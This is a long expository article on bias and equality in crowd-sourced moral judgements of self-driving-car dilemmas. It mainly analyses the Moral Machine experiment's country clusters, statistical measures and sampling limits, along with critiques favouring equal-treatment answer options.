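# Cultural and demographic bias in crowd-sourced moral judgements of machine dilemmas

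## What is being measured, and what "bias" and "equality" mean

A machine dilemma is a hypothetical case in which a machine must choose between options that each harm someone. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have put such cases to large numbers of people, mostly online, to learn how the public thinks a machine should choose. Some have proposed training machines on the answers. The answers vary by country, gender and age, and also with the wording of the question. Writers on the subject call many of these differences "bias", and they use "equality" to mean several different things, so both words need defining before the findings make sense.

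The best-known collection of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. In one of its cases, a self-driving car's brakes suddenly fail. If the car stays on course, it will kill a female doctor crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it will kill a male doctor crossing on a "go ahead" signal. The visitor sees a picture of each outcome, reads the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on one.

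### From a click to a label

Suppose a visitor clicks on the picture in which the car stays on course. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) turned each such click into two rows of data, one for each side of the dilemma. The woman's row records that she dies if the car does nothing, that she is a pedestrian, that she is crossing illegally and that she is female. The man's row records the same four kinds of fact about him. A last column, Y, holds 1 if the visitor spared the character and 0 if not, so here Y(woman) = 0 and Y(man) = 1. The two values always add up to 1, because a visitor cannot spare both doctors and cannot refuse to rank them except by leaving the page. A question format that makes the respondent favour one party and offers no neutral answer is called a "forced choice".

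No column holds the visitor's reason. Perhaps he blames the woman for ignoring the signal, or thinks a car should never swerve, or values men's lives more. One click cannot tell these apart, but a great many clicks can, up to a point, because the site shuffled the features at random. Across thousands of cases women cross legally about as often as men do, and the car's straight path threatens them about as often. Awad and colleagues could therefore compare how often women survived with how often men did, whatever else was in the picture. The difference is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE: the change in a character's chance of survival when one feature changes, averaged over all the others. If visitors spare the woman in 60 out of 100 cases that set a woman against a man, the AMCE is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. (It is easy to misread that figure as "20% of people prefer women". It corresponds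 to a 60–40 split of the choices.)

A verdict becomes a moral label once someone records it to train or test a machine. An annotator, usually working through an online platform, reads an item and records an answer. Developers store the pair and adjust a model until its outputs match the stored answers. For the two doctors, the pair would be a description of the scene and the word "stay". The Moral Machine's visitors never signed up as annotators, but their answers can also serve as labels. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, gave several language models, the programs behind chatbots, 6,500 dilemmas from the site's generator and compared the models' choices with the visitors'.

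According to *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), developers have often treated annotators as interchangeable, with little attention to their social and cultural backgrounds. This can do harm when annotators disagree and somebody has to pick an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's answers into one label or one machine policy. With the earlier 60–40 split, a majority vote produces the label "spare the woman" and discards the 40 dissenting answers. A developer could instead store the share, 0.60, which preserves the disagreement but still leaves open what the car should do.

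### Four things that go by the name of bias

A set of moral answers may be called biased because of who gave them. Awad and colleagues report that most of the visitors who filled in the Moral Machine's optional survey were male, had gone to college and were in their twenties or thirties. This is selection bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ from the population they stand for. Nearly half a million people filled in the survey, but that does not help much, because a larger sample of the same kinds of people makes the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the population's answer. Careful studies can have selection bias too. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries and limited the share of each gender and age group, but admitted only people who reported a high level of English. They did so to imitate ordinary annotation work,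 where people of many countries label English text. The requirement suits that purpose, but it means that the hundred people they recruited in Japan all read English well, and they may not think like the rest of Japan.

A question can also bias the answers, whoever responds. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly assigned British and American respondents to two versions of a survey on how to program self-driving cars. When respondents had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose to save women. When the survey added the option of treating both equally, 97.9% took it. Because assignment was random, differences between the two groups of respondents cannot explain a gap that large. Which version distorts opinion more is disputed, since the equal-treatment option has a slant of its own.

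Even a perfect sample answering a perfectly neutral question could give prejudiced answers, and a better survey would record that prejudice more accurately. In the Moral Machine's cases, visitors tended to spare characters of high social status over those of low status. Some of them later saw a slider for stating directly how much status should matter, and they favoured treating the two alike. In a 2020 reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues interpreted this difference as a possible implicit bias against lower-status victims, and thought that users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

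Some of what looks like bias may not be error. Awad and colleagues found that respondents from collectivistic cultures had a weaker preference for sparing the young over the old than respondents from individualistic ones, and they linked this to the respect that collectivistic cultures believe is due to older members of the community. Their evidence is a correlation across countries, and they do not claim to have found the mechanism. But if they are right, these respondents have accurately reported a different moral view, and an analyst who adjusted their answers towards the world average would be overriding that view rather than correcting an error.

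A gap between two countries can have several causes at once. Suppose respondents in one country spare thin characters over fat ones more often than respondents in another. One sample may be younger, or the word for "fat" may sound harsher in one of the languages. People in one country may hold fat people in more contempt, or may sincerely believe that a machine should protect whoever has more healthy years left. Reweighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population's make-up, corrects only for the difference in age.

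The line between a prejudice and a value is the hardest to draw, and I doubt that any survey could draw it alone.

In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction based on personal features, including age. By that standard, sparing a child because he is a child is discrimination. But Awad and colleagues list the same preference as one of three that could serve as building blocks for a machine ethics. The answers can at least show whether people stand by a preference when they can state it openly, as with the status slider. This helps somewhat in deciding whether the preference is a bias, although people can also endorse their prejudices.

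Computer scientists sometimes use the word "bias" more loosely still. Vida and colleagues define a language model's "moral bias" as its preferences across the Moral Machine's nine factors, and measure its strength by how far those preferences depart from random choice. A model that reliably saved people rather than dogs would have considerable moral bias in this sense. They add that these dilemmas have no ground truth and that human answers serve only as reference values. A high score therefore does not mean that the model has made a mistake.

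### Four things that go by the name of equality

Bigman and Gray added an answer in which the car treats both parties "equally". Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this does not specify what the car should do. They think most people who pick such an answer want feature-blindness, the policy of ignoring a personal feature, such as sex or body shape, when deciding whom to spare. They call this impartiality, a term they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who uses it in a purely negative sense to mean that a certain consideration must have no influence on the choice. Suppose a car is heading towards a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. If the car ignores sex and follows a fixed rule never to swerve, the woman dies. The decision was impartial because her sex played no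 part in it, but she did not have an equal chance of surviving. A coin toss would also have ignored sex, but it would have given her an equal chance.

An AMCE close to zero means that a crowd has little or no net preference, which is different from each respondent treating the groups equally. If all of 100 respondents ignore body shape, the fit and the large survive about equally often and the AMCE is near zero. It is also zero if 50 respondents always spare the fit and the other 50 always spare the large, although nobody in that crowd ignores body shape. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues correctly observe that visitors who wanted cars to be blind to age could have ignored age in their own clicks, and that the preference for the young would have disappeared if millions had done so. However, the absence of a preference would not show that millions of people had ignored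 age.

People also justify their verdicts by saying that every life is worth the same, but this appeal to equality can support conflicting verdicts. If a car must hit either three pedestrians or one, a respondent may say that each person counts equally and that the car should therefore save the three. Another may say that each person deserves an equal chance, and toss a coin. Counting how often respondents mention equality therefore doesn't measure support for any particular policy.

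Moral psychologists use "equality" more broadly. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire with data from 25 populations and concluded that fairness, which earlier versions had treated as one concern, was really two, equality and proportionality. Equality covers intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes for individuals. Proportionality is the intuition that people should be rewarded according to their merit or contribution. Scores on the two vary within populations as well as between them. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (2026) reports that support for equality falls with age and that women score higher on it than men. A difference between two national samples may therefore come partly from differences in the participants' age and gender. These are also general attitudes, and they do not determine how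 a person would want a car to steer.

A respondent can be feature-blind without showing any of the other three kinds of equality. An imaginary engineer, for example, thinks that pay should follow contribution, so she would score high on proportionality and low on equality. She also thinks that a self-driving car must ignore body shape, but the reason she gives is that cameras misjudge bodies in bad light, and she does not mention equality. On the Moral Machine, she always lets the car stay on course. Each session of 13 dilemmas includes two that set fitter characters against less fit ones, and the site randomly decides which group survives if the car stays on course. She therefore has a one in four chance of sparing the fitter group both times, which would make her record look like a preference for the fit. Across many respondents like her, these chance results cancel out.

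### Harm that depends on appearance

Appearance-based harm is harm that falls on someone because of how they look, meaning that the look itself counts against them. Using appearance as evidence of something else, such as age or sex, does not meet this definition. Every verdict uses appearance in that way, because a car identifies people from camera images, and Moral Machine respondents, who see small drawings, are in much the same position.

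The Moral Machine's nearest measure is its comparison of "fit" with "large" characters. Awad and colleagues sorted six of their characters into three levels of physical fitness, with a large man and woman at the bottom, an ordinary man and woman in the middle, and a male and a female athlete at the top. The site then set characters of the same sex from different levels against each other. One of the three pairings of levels, ordinary people against athletes, includes no large person.

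Body shape also mixes looks with health. Paulo and colleagues take "fit" to mean "healthy", which is a natural reading, but visitors who do not open the written description see only a drawing of a body. Someone who spares the athlete and lets the large man die may find large bodies unattractive, or may assume that the athlete has more years to live. Only the first is a judgement about looks, though the second may also be wrong or unfair. To separate them, a survey would need two characters who differ in build but not in health, or in health but not in build, and the site's twenty characters include no such pair. If respondents in one country spare the fit more often than respondents in another, they may dislike large bodies more or care more about health, and we cannot tell from their clicks how much each contributes. Race and disability, which Bigman and Gray mention as features that the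 Moral Machine left out, would also have raised questions of appearance.

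## The Moral Machine survey: differences by region and by respondent

Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million choices on the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues wanted this many choices because a dozen preferences combine into millions of possible cases, and they hoped to compare countries. Their results support some claims about how respondents in Europe and Asia differ, especially on age, but give much weaker support to others, including those about body shape.

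### How the site put a session together

Each session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six features of the characters at risk (sex, age, physical fitness, social status, species and number), with two dilemmas for each feature. For an age dilemma, the site draws one to five same-sex pairs of characters, such as a boy and an old man, and puts the younger characters on one side and the older ones on the other. For a dilemma about numbers, it puts identical groups on both sides and then adds characters to one of them. The remaining dilemma is fully random, so it could have two executives and a cat on one side and a pregnant woman on the other.

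For every dilemma, the site also picks at random which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians have a green signal, a red one or none. These three features bring the number of factors to nine. Awad and colleagues count 25,594,686 possible dilemmas, excluding the fully random ones, so visitors rarely saw the same one twice.

At the end of a session, the site showed visitors which character they had spared most, which they had sacrificed most, and how their priorities compared with everyone else's. They could share this page with friends, which presumably helped the site spread. Visitors who started a second session therefore knew how they differed from the average and might adjust their answers. To check for this, Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis with only each visitor's first complete session, and the effects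 had the same direction and roughly the same size.

The site opened in English. Between November 2016 and March 2017, the team added Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Two bilingual native speakers translated each version and checked it by translating it back. The site still had no Polish, Turkish or Indonesian version. Visitors from those countries could play anyway because the dilemmas are mostly pictures, but those who did may have been more comfortable using foreign websites than their compatriots.

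The site inferred each visitor's country from their IP address, which shows where they were when they answered, not where they grew up. A Korean student in Paris therefore counts as a respondent from France.

### From clicks to AMCEs

The AMCE averages over everything else in the scene, such as which group the car is heading for. Suppose visitors answer 200 age dilemmas. In 100 of them the car is heading for the younger group, and visitors save that group 70 times by making the car swerve. In the other 100 the car is heading for the older group, and visitors save the younger group 80 times by letting the car continue straight. The young survive 150 times out of 200 and the old 50 times, so the AMCE for youth is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

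The same clicks also give an AMCE for inaction. Visitors let the car stay on course in 30 + 80 = 110 of the 200 cases and made it swerve in the other 90, so this AMCE is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

Awad and colleagues report worldwide figures close to these invented ones, 0.49 for sparing the young and 0.06 for inaction. An AMCE of 0.49 means that visitors saved the younger group in about 74.5% of the age dilemmas. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were stronger. The weaker preferences, in descending order, were for lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers, high status over low, fit over large, women over men, pedestrians over passengers, and inaction over swerving.

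The size of these numbers depends partly on the design. Nearly every age dilemma set young against old, and none in the main analysis set old people against other old people. The team later added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides but left them out of the published averages. Awad and colleagues expected that including them, with equal weight, would halve the AMCEs for age, sex, fitness, status and species. When both groups are old, one lives and one dies whatever the visitor chooses, so such cases pull the average towards zero. The AMCE of 0.49 therefore applies to choices between young and old people, and does not measure how much age would matter in real traffic, where people of similar ages are often on both sides.

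Labels such as "higher status" can also be broader than what the site tested. For the status result, Awad and colleagues used only the dilemmas that set male or female executives against a homeless person. Respondents from a country with a weak preference on this factor distinguished less between executives and homeless people, but they may still rank doctors above criminals.

When single characters in the random dilemmas were compared with an ordinary adult, a girl's chance of survival was 0.15 higher. Awad and colleagues found that the large woman and the large man were spared less often than any doctor, athlete or executive but more often than the homeless person and the elderly, and that the criminal was spared less often than the dog.

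### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then standardised them. If the average country has an AMCE of 0.50 on some factor, and countries typically differ from that average by 0.05, a country at 0.40 scores −2. Standardising gives all nine factors equal weight in measuring how similar countries are, even though the countries' AMCEs span only about 0.1 for inaction and about 0.4 for humans over pets.

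The clustering procedure starts with each country as its own group. At each step it merges the two groups whose merger least increases the variation within groups, until only one group is left. The merges form a tree, and cutting it near the top gives three clusters, which Awad and colleagues called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, China and Taiwan, along with mostly Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and several territories with historical ties to France.

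The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of higher status are both much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one. Awad and colleagues report a correlation of 0.47 between the two preferences across countries, so these findings are not fully independent. Visitors from the Eastern cluster seem to have given less weight to age and status, but their answers don't show whether they did so because they wanted a car to treat people alike.

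The Southern cluster stood out for its strong preference for sparing women and fit characters, and for its much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Visitors in the Western cluster leaned more than others towards letting the car stay on course.

The most striking result on fitness concerns the Southern cluster and is not a contrast between Europe and Asia. All the national AMCEs for fitness fall roughly between 0.05 and 0.25. Visitors saved the fitter group in a little over half of the fitness dilemmas in the country with the weakest preference, and in just over 60% in the country with the strongest.

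Preferences for sparing the larger number of lives differ most sharply between individual countries. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, a press report on the study, gives ranks among the 117 countries in the project's public comparison tool. The United States ranked 14th for sparing the larger group, China 113th and Japan last.

According to Awad and colleagues, the three clusters differ little in their weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and their moderate preference for sparing people who cross legally. But countries within a cluster can differ widely. Quartz reports that Japan and China, both in the Eastern cluster, ranked first and 116th in the world for sparing pedestrians. China ranked 9th for sparing people who cross legally, and India 97th. The large Asian countries do agree on age, with India ranked 99th for sparing the young,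 Japan 103rd, South Korea 110th and China 115th.

### Countries outside the expected cluster

Cutting the tree lower down splits the three big clusters into smaller groups, of which Awad and colleagues list nine. One group in the Southern cluster contains five European countries (France, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Malta) and Mongolia. Another Southern group is mostly Latin American but also includes Turkey, Azerbaijan and the Philippines.

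The Western cluster includes several Asian countries. Vietnam is in the same small group as the United States and Britain, Kazakhstan and Georgia are grouped with Poland and Russia, and Singapore and Sri Lanka are also in the cluster. Conversely, Macedonia (now North Macedonia) is in the Eastern cluster, in a group with India, Iran and Pakistan.

Brazil counts as Western, unlike most of Latin America. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the ten Western countries with the most participants, and the paper's ten Eastern countries include India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Reading "Western" as "European" or "Eastern" as "East Asian" would therefore misplace quite a few countries. The cluster with the strong preference for fit characters includes countries in both Europe and Asia.

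Awad and colleagues compared their nine clusters of countries with the nine groups on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which sorts countries by the values people report in international surveys. About 59% of countries belonged to the cultural group that was most common in their cluster. This match was far better than any of 1,000 random sortings produced, so the answers do carry information about culture. However, about two in five countries were in clusters where another cultural group was most common.

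The borders between groups of countries also depend on the clustering method. Awad and colleagues compared several methods using two measures of how compact and well separated the resulting groups were. Theirs did relatively well overall, but one alternative scored better on the first measure, and another scored better on the second when there were fewer than ten groups. They call the pattern "fairly robust", which is reasonable for its broad outline but may overstate how reliably the method places a country near a border.

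Some national samples were also too small to rank reliably, with sizes ranging from 101 to 448,125 respondents. If 101 people complete one session each, they answer 202 dilemmas about fitness, and the resulting AMCE has a margin of error of about ±0.14 from chance alone. The countries with the weakest and strongest preferences on this factor differ by only about 0.2, so a territory with a hundred respondents could rank almost anywhere.

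Translation is unlikely to explain the overall pattern of clusters, even though several countries in the Southern cluster speak French. To test whether language had produced the clusters, Awad and colleagues dropped every answer for which the visitor had opened the written description, leaving only answers based on the pictures. The same three clusters appeared, with small changes mostly among the French-linked countries. The researchers also point out that Spain and Spanish-speaking Latin America are in different clusters.

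### What the differences go with

Awad and colleagues found several relations between a country's answers and other facts about it, which would not exist if the clicks were mere noise. The coefficient in the table is Spearman's ρ, which compares the order of countries on two measures. It is 1 when the orders match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measure of the country | Preference on the Moral Machine | ρ | Countries |
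|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more lives | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Income inequality | Sparing higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| National income per head | Sparing the lawful | 0.34 | 110 |
| Rule of law | Sparing the lawful | 0.30 | 122 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from the United States on all nine preferences | 0.49 | 72 |

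These correlations are moderate. In a regression on 65 countries, for example, cultural and geographical distance from the United States together accounted for only 18% of the differences in how countries answered.

The result on inequality bears most directly on equal treatment. Respondents in countries with more unequal incomes favoured executives over homeless people more strongly. Awad and colleagues suggest that encountering inequality every day may influence people's moral judgements, or that a country's egalitarian norms may influence both how much inequality it tolerates and how its people answer the dilemmas. The correlation is consistent with either explanation.

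The correlation could also come from who visited the site. Awad and colleagues say in their supplement that people of high status are probably overrepresented in the sample, especially in unequal countries. If such people favour others of high status, the correlation could appear even if the public held the same views in every country. Their analysis of individuals counts somewhat against this, because income made little difference to people's answers. But they measured income in dollar brackets, the lowest below $10,000 and the highest above $80,000, which are a poor guide to who counts as rich in Honduras or Nepal.

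The other correlations have similar problems. The individualism scores come from the psychologist Geert Hofstede and rest largely on 30 questions put to IBM employees around the world, who may be no more typical of their countries than the Moral Machine's visitors are. Countries are also not independent of one another, and related countries provide less evidence for a correlation than the same number of unrelated ones would. Latin American countries, for example, share languages, a religion and a colonial history. Many have high inequality, and most are in the cluster with the strongest preference for high status.

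Awad and colleagues make no causal claims, but they report that the results hold after they control for several other national characteristics. They also argue that the correlations, together with the fit between clusters and cultures, are a good sign that the data are reliable. These patterns are evidence against noise, because random clicking would not correlate with the rule of law. They are weaker evidence that the respondents represent their countries. The kinds of people who get online and choose to use a website about driverless cars probably also vary with national income and institutions, and this selection could produce orderly correlations too.

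### Differences between respondents

From October 2016, visitors could fill in a survey about themselves, and the analysis covers 492,921 people who did. Awad and colleagues tested whether age, sex, education, income, politics or religion changed any of the nine preferences after allowing for the other five characteristics. All the effects were below 0.1. The effects of sex and religion were among the largest. Men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, and more religious people were more inclined to spare humans over pets.

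The article gives these two effects as "0.06%" and "0.09%". If the limit of 0.1 is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, the percent signs are probably a mistake and 0.06 means six percentage points. That difference is modest, but not negligible for a preference as weak as the one for women over men.

No respondent characteristic had a large enough effect to reverse a preference. For each characteristic, Awad and colleagues compared two groups, such as the most conservative quarter of respondents and the most progressive quarter, and recalculated all nine AMCEs for each group. Every AMCE stayed positive. Both men and women preferred to spare women, and older respondents still preferred to spare the young. Kim and colleagues, who reused these figures as a benchmark for language models, found the widest gaps between human subgroups on age and sex.

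Awad and colleagues conclude that individual differences matter for theory but are "not essential information for policymakers". Someone choosing a single rule for all cars may agree, since every group's preferences go in the same direction. The conclusion is weaker when the strength of a preference matters, for instance when a car has to weigh one person's age against the fact that another is crossing legally.

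Visitors always answered the survey after the dilemmas, so their choices may have influenced what they said about their politics or religion. They are less likely to have changed their answers about age or sex. Awad and colleagues do not list the respondent's country among the variables in their regression. If very religious respondents came disproportionately from certain countries, part of the apparent effect of religion may be due to country, and some national differences may be due to religion.

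### Who chose to take part

Men made up about 70% of the mostly young, college-educated people who filled in the survey. Correcting for sex alone would change the results little. If men are six percentage points less likely than women to spare a woman, reducing their share of the sample from 70% to 50% would raise the overall rate of sparing women by only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points. By the same reasoning, differences in the mix of men and women can hardly explain the larger gaps between countries.

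Awad and colleagues tried a fuller correction for the United States. They sorted 15 million people from census data, along with their own American respondents, into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education. If women in a certain age band with a graduate degree and a middling income made up 2% of the population but 0.5% of the respondents, each of their answers would count four times. Twenty cells, covering less than 4% of the population, contained no respondents, so the researchers dropped them.

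Reweighting made little difference overall. The five strongest preferences changed only slightly and kept their order, but the preference for pedestrians over passengers, one of the weakest, shifted noticeably.

This is reassuring about the four characteristics used, at least in America. But the method assumes that visitors to the site think like non-visitors in the same cell. Awad and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it is hard to test. A retired nurse who seeks out a quiz about driverless cars may differ from other retired nurses in ways that no census records. They also did not repeat the exercise for the other 129 countries. In places where few people are online, visitors may be less typical of their country than American visitors are of theirs, which could distort comparisons between countries even if the American figures are sound.

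Awad and colleagues also defend the sample by saying that it is close to the technically minded, internet-connected people who are interested in driverless cars and likely to buy them first. That may be true, but a car's decisions also affect pedestrians who will never own one.

The worldwide averages depend on traffic to the site in another way. The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France supplied more visitors than most countries, so their answers count for more in the global figure of 0.49 for sparing the young. Counting every country equally would make Luxembourg matter as much as China, while weighting countries by population would put much of the weight on the visitors from China and India. Any global figure requires a choice of weighting, and Awad and colleagues think that each option is defensible and open to criticism.

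### What a country score of 0.00 means

The project's website lets readers click on a country and see its score on each factor. These scores are easy to misread, because they are not AMCEs. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, traced them back to the underlying data and checked the formula:

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

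On each factor, the country with the weakest preference among 117 gets 0.00 and the country with the strongest gets 1.00. Four countries score as follows:

| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more lives | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sparing higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more lives because it ranks last on this preference, but visitors there still saved the larger group in about 69% of cases (AMCE 0.374). In the top-ranked country, the figure is roughly 80% (AMCE about 0.60), so the full scale from 0.00 to 1.00 covers some 11 percentage points.

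By Ng and Kasneci's formula, a score of 0.50 is the midpoint between the two extremes, not an even split of visitors between the two options. They describe it as the median country's strength of preference, but the median country may lie well above or below it. For example, Japan's score of 0.28 for sparing the young ranks it 103rd of 117 countries, but would rank it around 84th if countries were spread evenly along the scale.

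The countries with the highest and lowest values set the scale, so one unusual country can change every other country's score. In the full set of 130 countries, Guernsey has the strongest preference for the young, with an AMCE of 0.642, followed by Réunion. Ng and Kasneci could reproduce the website's age scores only by leaving out both, which lowers the maximum to 0.585 and changes the scores of the four countries by up to 0.12, but not their order. Scores also cannot be compared across factors. Mexico's scores of 0.68 for the young and 0.63 for higher status show where it stands relative to other countries, so they do not mean that Mexican visitors cared almost as much about status as about age.

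Readers can make the same mistake with country rankings. Ng and Kasneci confirmed from the published data that visitors in all 130 countries, on average, favoured the young, the larger group and the person of higher status. Quartz, however, took the low ranks of China, Japan, South Korea and India on sparing the young to mean that people there were more likely to save the old. Awad and colleagues also found a preference for saving women in nearly every country, but Quartz wrote that Eastern nations had none.

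## Does a weak preference mean a wish for equal treatment?

Visitors from the Eastern cluster gave less weight to age and status than other visitors did. This does not by itself show that they care more about treating people alike, because a wish for equal treatment is only one of several possible causes of a small AMCE.

### Different crowds with the same score

The AMCE for body shape is zero in a country where everyone ignores body shape, but also in a country split evenly between people who always spare the fit and people who always spare the large. In the divided country, a car that ignored body shape would go against every respondent's choices.

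Individual answers could distinguish a country where everyone ignores body shape from one divided evenly between people who always spare the fitter group and people who always spare the less fit, even though the two countries have the same average. Each visitor faces two fitness dilemmas. If everyone ignores body shape, about half of the visitors will by chance spare the fitter group in one dilemma and the less fit group in the other, whereas nobody in the divided country will. Awad and colleagues released the individual answers as well as the national figures, so a researcher could count these split pairs in each country.

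Most national AMCEs are above zero, and a little algebra shows how much they reveal. Suppose that a share *p* of a country's visitors always spare the young, a share *q* always spare the old, and the rest ignore age. Then:

AMCE = *p* − *q*

An AMCE of 0.40 could come from a country where 40% of people always spare the young and 60% ignore age, or from one where 70% always spare the young, 30% always spare the old and nobody ignores age. The AMCE therefore sets only an upper limit on the share of people who ignore a feature, which is 1 minus the AMCE, or 60% here. A weaker preference raises this limit, but the true share could still be anywhere from zero up to that limit.

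The worldwide AMCE of 0.49 for age means that at most 51% of respondents could be ignoring age. For fitness, national AMCEs range from about 0.05 to 0.25, so the maximum share ranges from about 95% down to 75%. The responses in every country could therefore come from a population in which a large majority ignore body shape or from one in which nobody does.

### Could careless clicking explain the Eastern cluster?

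Visitors who click at random also pull an AMCE towards zero. If 20% of a country's visitors click at random and the other 80% have an AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young, the country's AMCE is 0.8 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0 ≈ 0.39. The country would then appear to have a weaker preference for the young than one with fewer random clickers, even if the attentive visitors in both countries had the same preferences.

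The Moral Machine did little to screen out such visitors. Awad and colleagues dropped 33,838 answers that took more than 30 minutes, but set no minimum time. And 20% is not a wild figure for inattention in online surveys. In the main survey by Bigman and Gray, 647 of 2,999 participants, or about 22%, failed at least one attention check. (Failing a check is not the same as answering everything at random, and people who visit a website out of curiosity may be more attentive than paid participants, or less.)

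However, random clicking should weaken all nine preferences by the same proportion. If it cut the preference for the young by a fifth, it should also cut the preference for pedestrians who cross legally by a fifth, say from 0.35 to 0.28. Awad and colleagues found that the preference for lawful pedestrians was about equally strong in all three clusters. Careless clicking could still explain the results if attentive Eastern visitors cared more about lawfulness than anyone else, by just enough to offset the random clicks, but that would be quite a coincidence. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was also about equal across clusters, but this is weaker evidence because the effect is small, so a reduction of a fifth would be easy to miss.

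Random clicking does not explain the results for individual countries well either. In the scores that Ng and Kasneci list, China is below Japan for sparing the young but above it for sparing more lives. If the two countries differed only in how many people clicked at random, the same one would be lower both times. Quartz also reports that Japan ranks high on sparing pedestrians and China on sparing the lawful, which one would not expect if many people in those countries clicked at random.

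The supplement to the Moral Machine article provides a broader check. If random clicking varied a lot between countries, a country with one weak preference would tend to have nine weak ones. Awad and colleagues found notable correlations across countries in only four of the 36 pairs of preferences. Two of the four involve age (with number and with status), so those preferences may share some influence, but it does not seem to extend to the rest.

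Inattention to particular details is harder to rule out. A visitor might notice the traffic signals but miss that one of the small figures is elderly, which would weaken the preference about age but not the one about lawfulness. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among visitors who had opened the written description of a case, and concluded that their published figures may be underestimates, though people who open descriptions may also be more careful in general. If Eastern visitors misread the drawings more often than others, they would appear to care less about age and status, but there is no direct evidence that they did. A reasonable test would be to compare the clusters using only answers from people who had opened the description. The team's check for language effects instead kept only the answers based on pictures.

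So random clicking is probably not the main reason for the Eastern cluster's results. But the results still don't show that visitors there wanted equal treatment, because the site never gave anyone a way to ask for it.

### Adding equal treatment as an answer

Bigman and Gray argued that the Moral Machine finds preferences for inequality because its format is "relatively insensitive to preferences for equality". In their thought experiment, the site forces visitors to choose between Black and white people. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but Bigman and Gray argued that nobody should infer from them that the public wants cars that discriminate by race. They thought the same applied to sex, age and class.

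For their first study, in April 2019, they used the platform Prolific to recruit British and American samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, sex and ethnicity. After removing those who failed attention checks, they had 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. They dropped the Moral Machine's composite scenes and asked about one feature at a time. Participants in the forced-choice group, for example, chose whether self-driving cars should be programmed to kill elderly people and save children or the reverse. The other group could also answer that the cars should treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

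The forced-choice group's answers closely matched the worldwide Moral Machine results, so the simpler questions and the new sample are unlikely to explain the other group's answers. In that other group, equal treatment was the most common answer on every feature except whether to save more people or fewer, which was one of eight. When the choice was between men and women, equal treatment received 97.9% of the answers.

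These figures also bear on the Moral Machine team's defence that visitors who wanted cars to ignore a feature could have ignored it in their own clicks. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, so nearly everyone in the forced-choice group would presumably have picked equal treatment of the sexes if it had been offered. If they had ignored sex when that option was missing, about half would have saved the women. But 87.7% did, so at most about a quarter can have chosen without regard to sex. Most people who want equal treatment still seem to use the feature when they have to choose. The test is a little unfair to the defence, because a question that mentions only sex gives people nothing else to base their choice on, whereas a Moral Machine visitor could have decided by the traffic signal or let the car stay on course.

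A strong preference can also coexist with a wish for equal treatment. The forced-choice group strongly preferred saving women, equivalent to an AMCE of about 0.75, yet it came from a population that almost unanimously favoured equal treatment. A weaker preference is therefore poor evidence that the wish for equal treatment is more common.

People in the first study might have liked the third answer merely because it doesn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. This time the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Of the participants, 92.6% preferred to ignore sex, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status, but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

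In the third study, researchers asked 993 Americans from the same marketplace which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car would consider only what they called structural features, such as how many people were at risk and whether the car had to swerve. The other would also consider personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. But participants could not choose among the personal features, so someone who wanted a car to protect children but not the rich might well have rejected the second car because it considered status. The result is good evidence against cars that use all these features together, but much weaker evidence about any one of them.

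### How much depends on the wording

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agreed that how researchers measure preferences can affect what they find, but they objected to the new option. In the first study, two of the three answers specified whom the car would kill, while "treat equally" sounded like something nobody could oppose. They pointed out that the option could be described just as accurately as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which is much less appealing.

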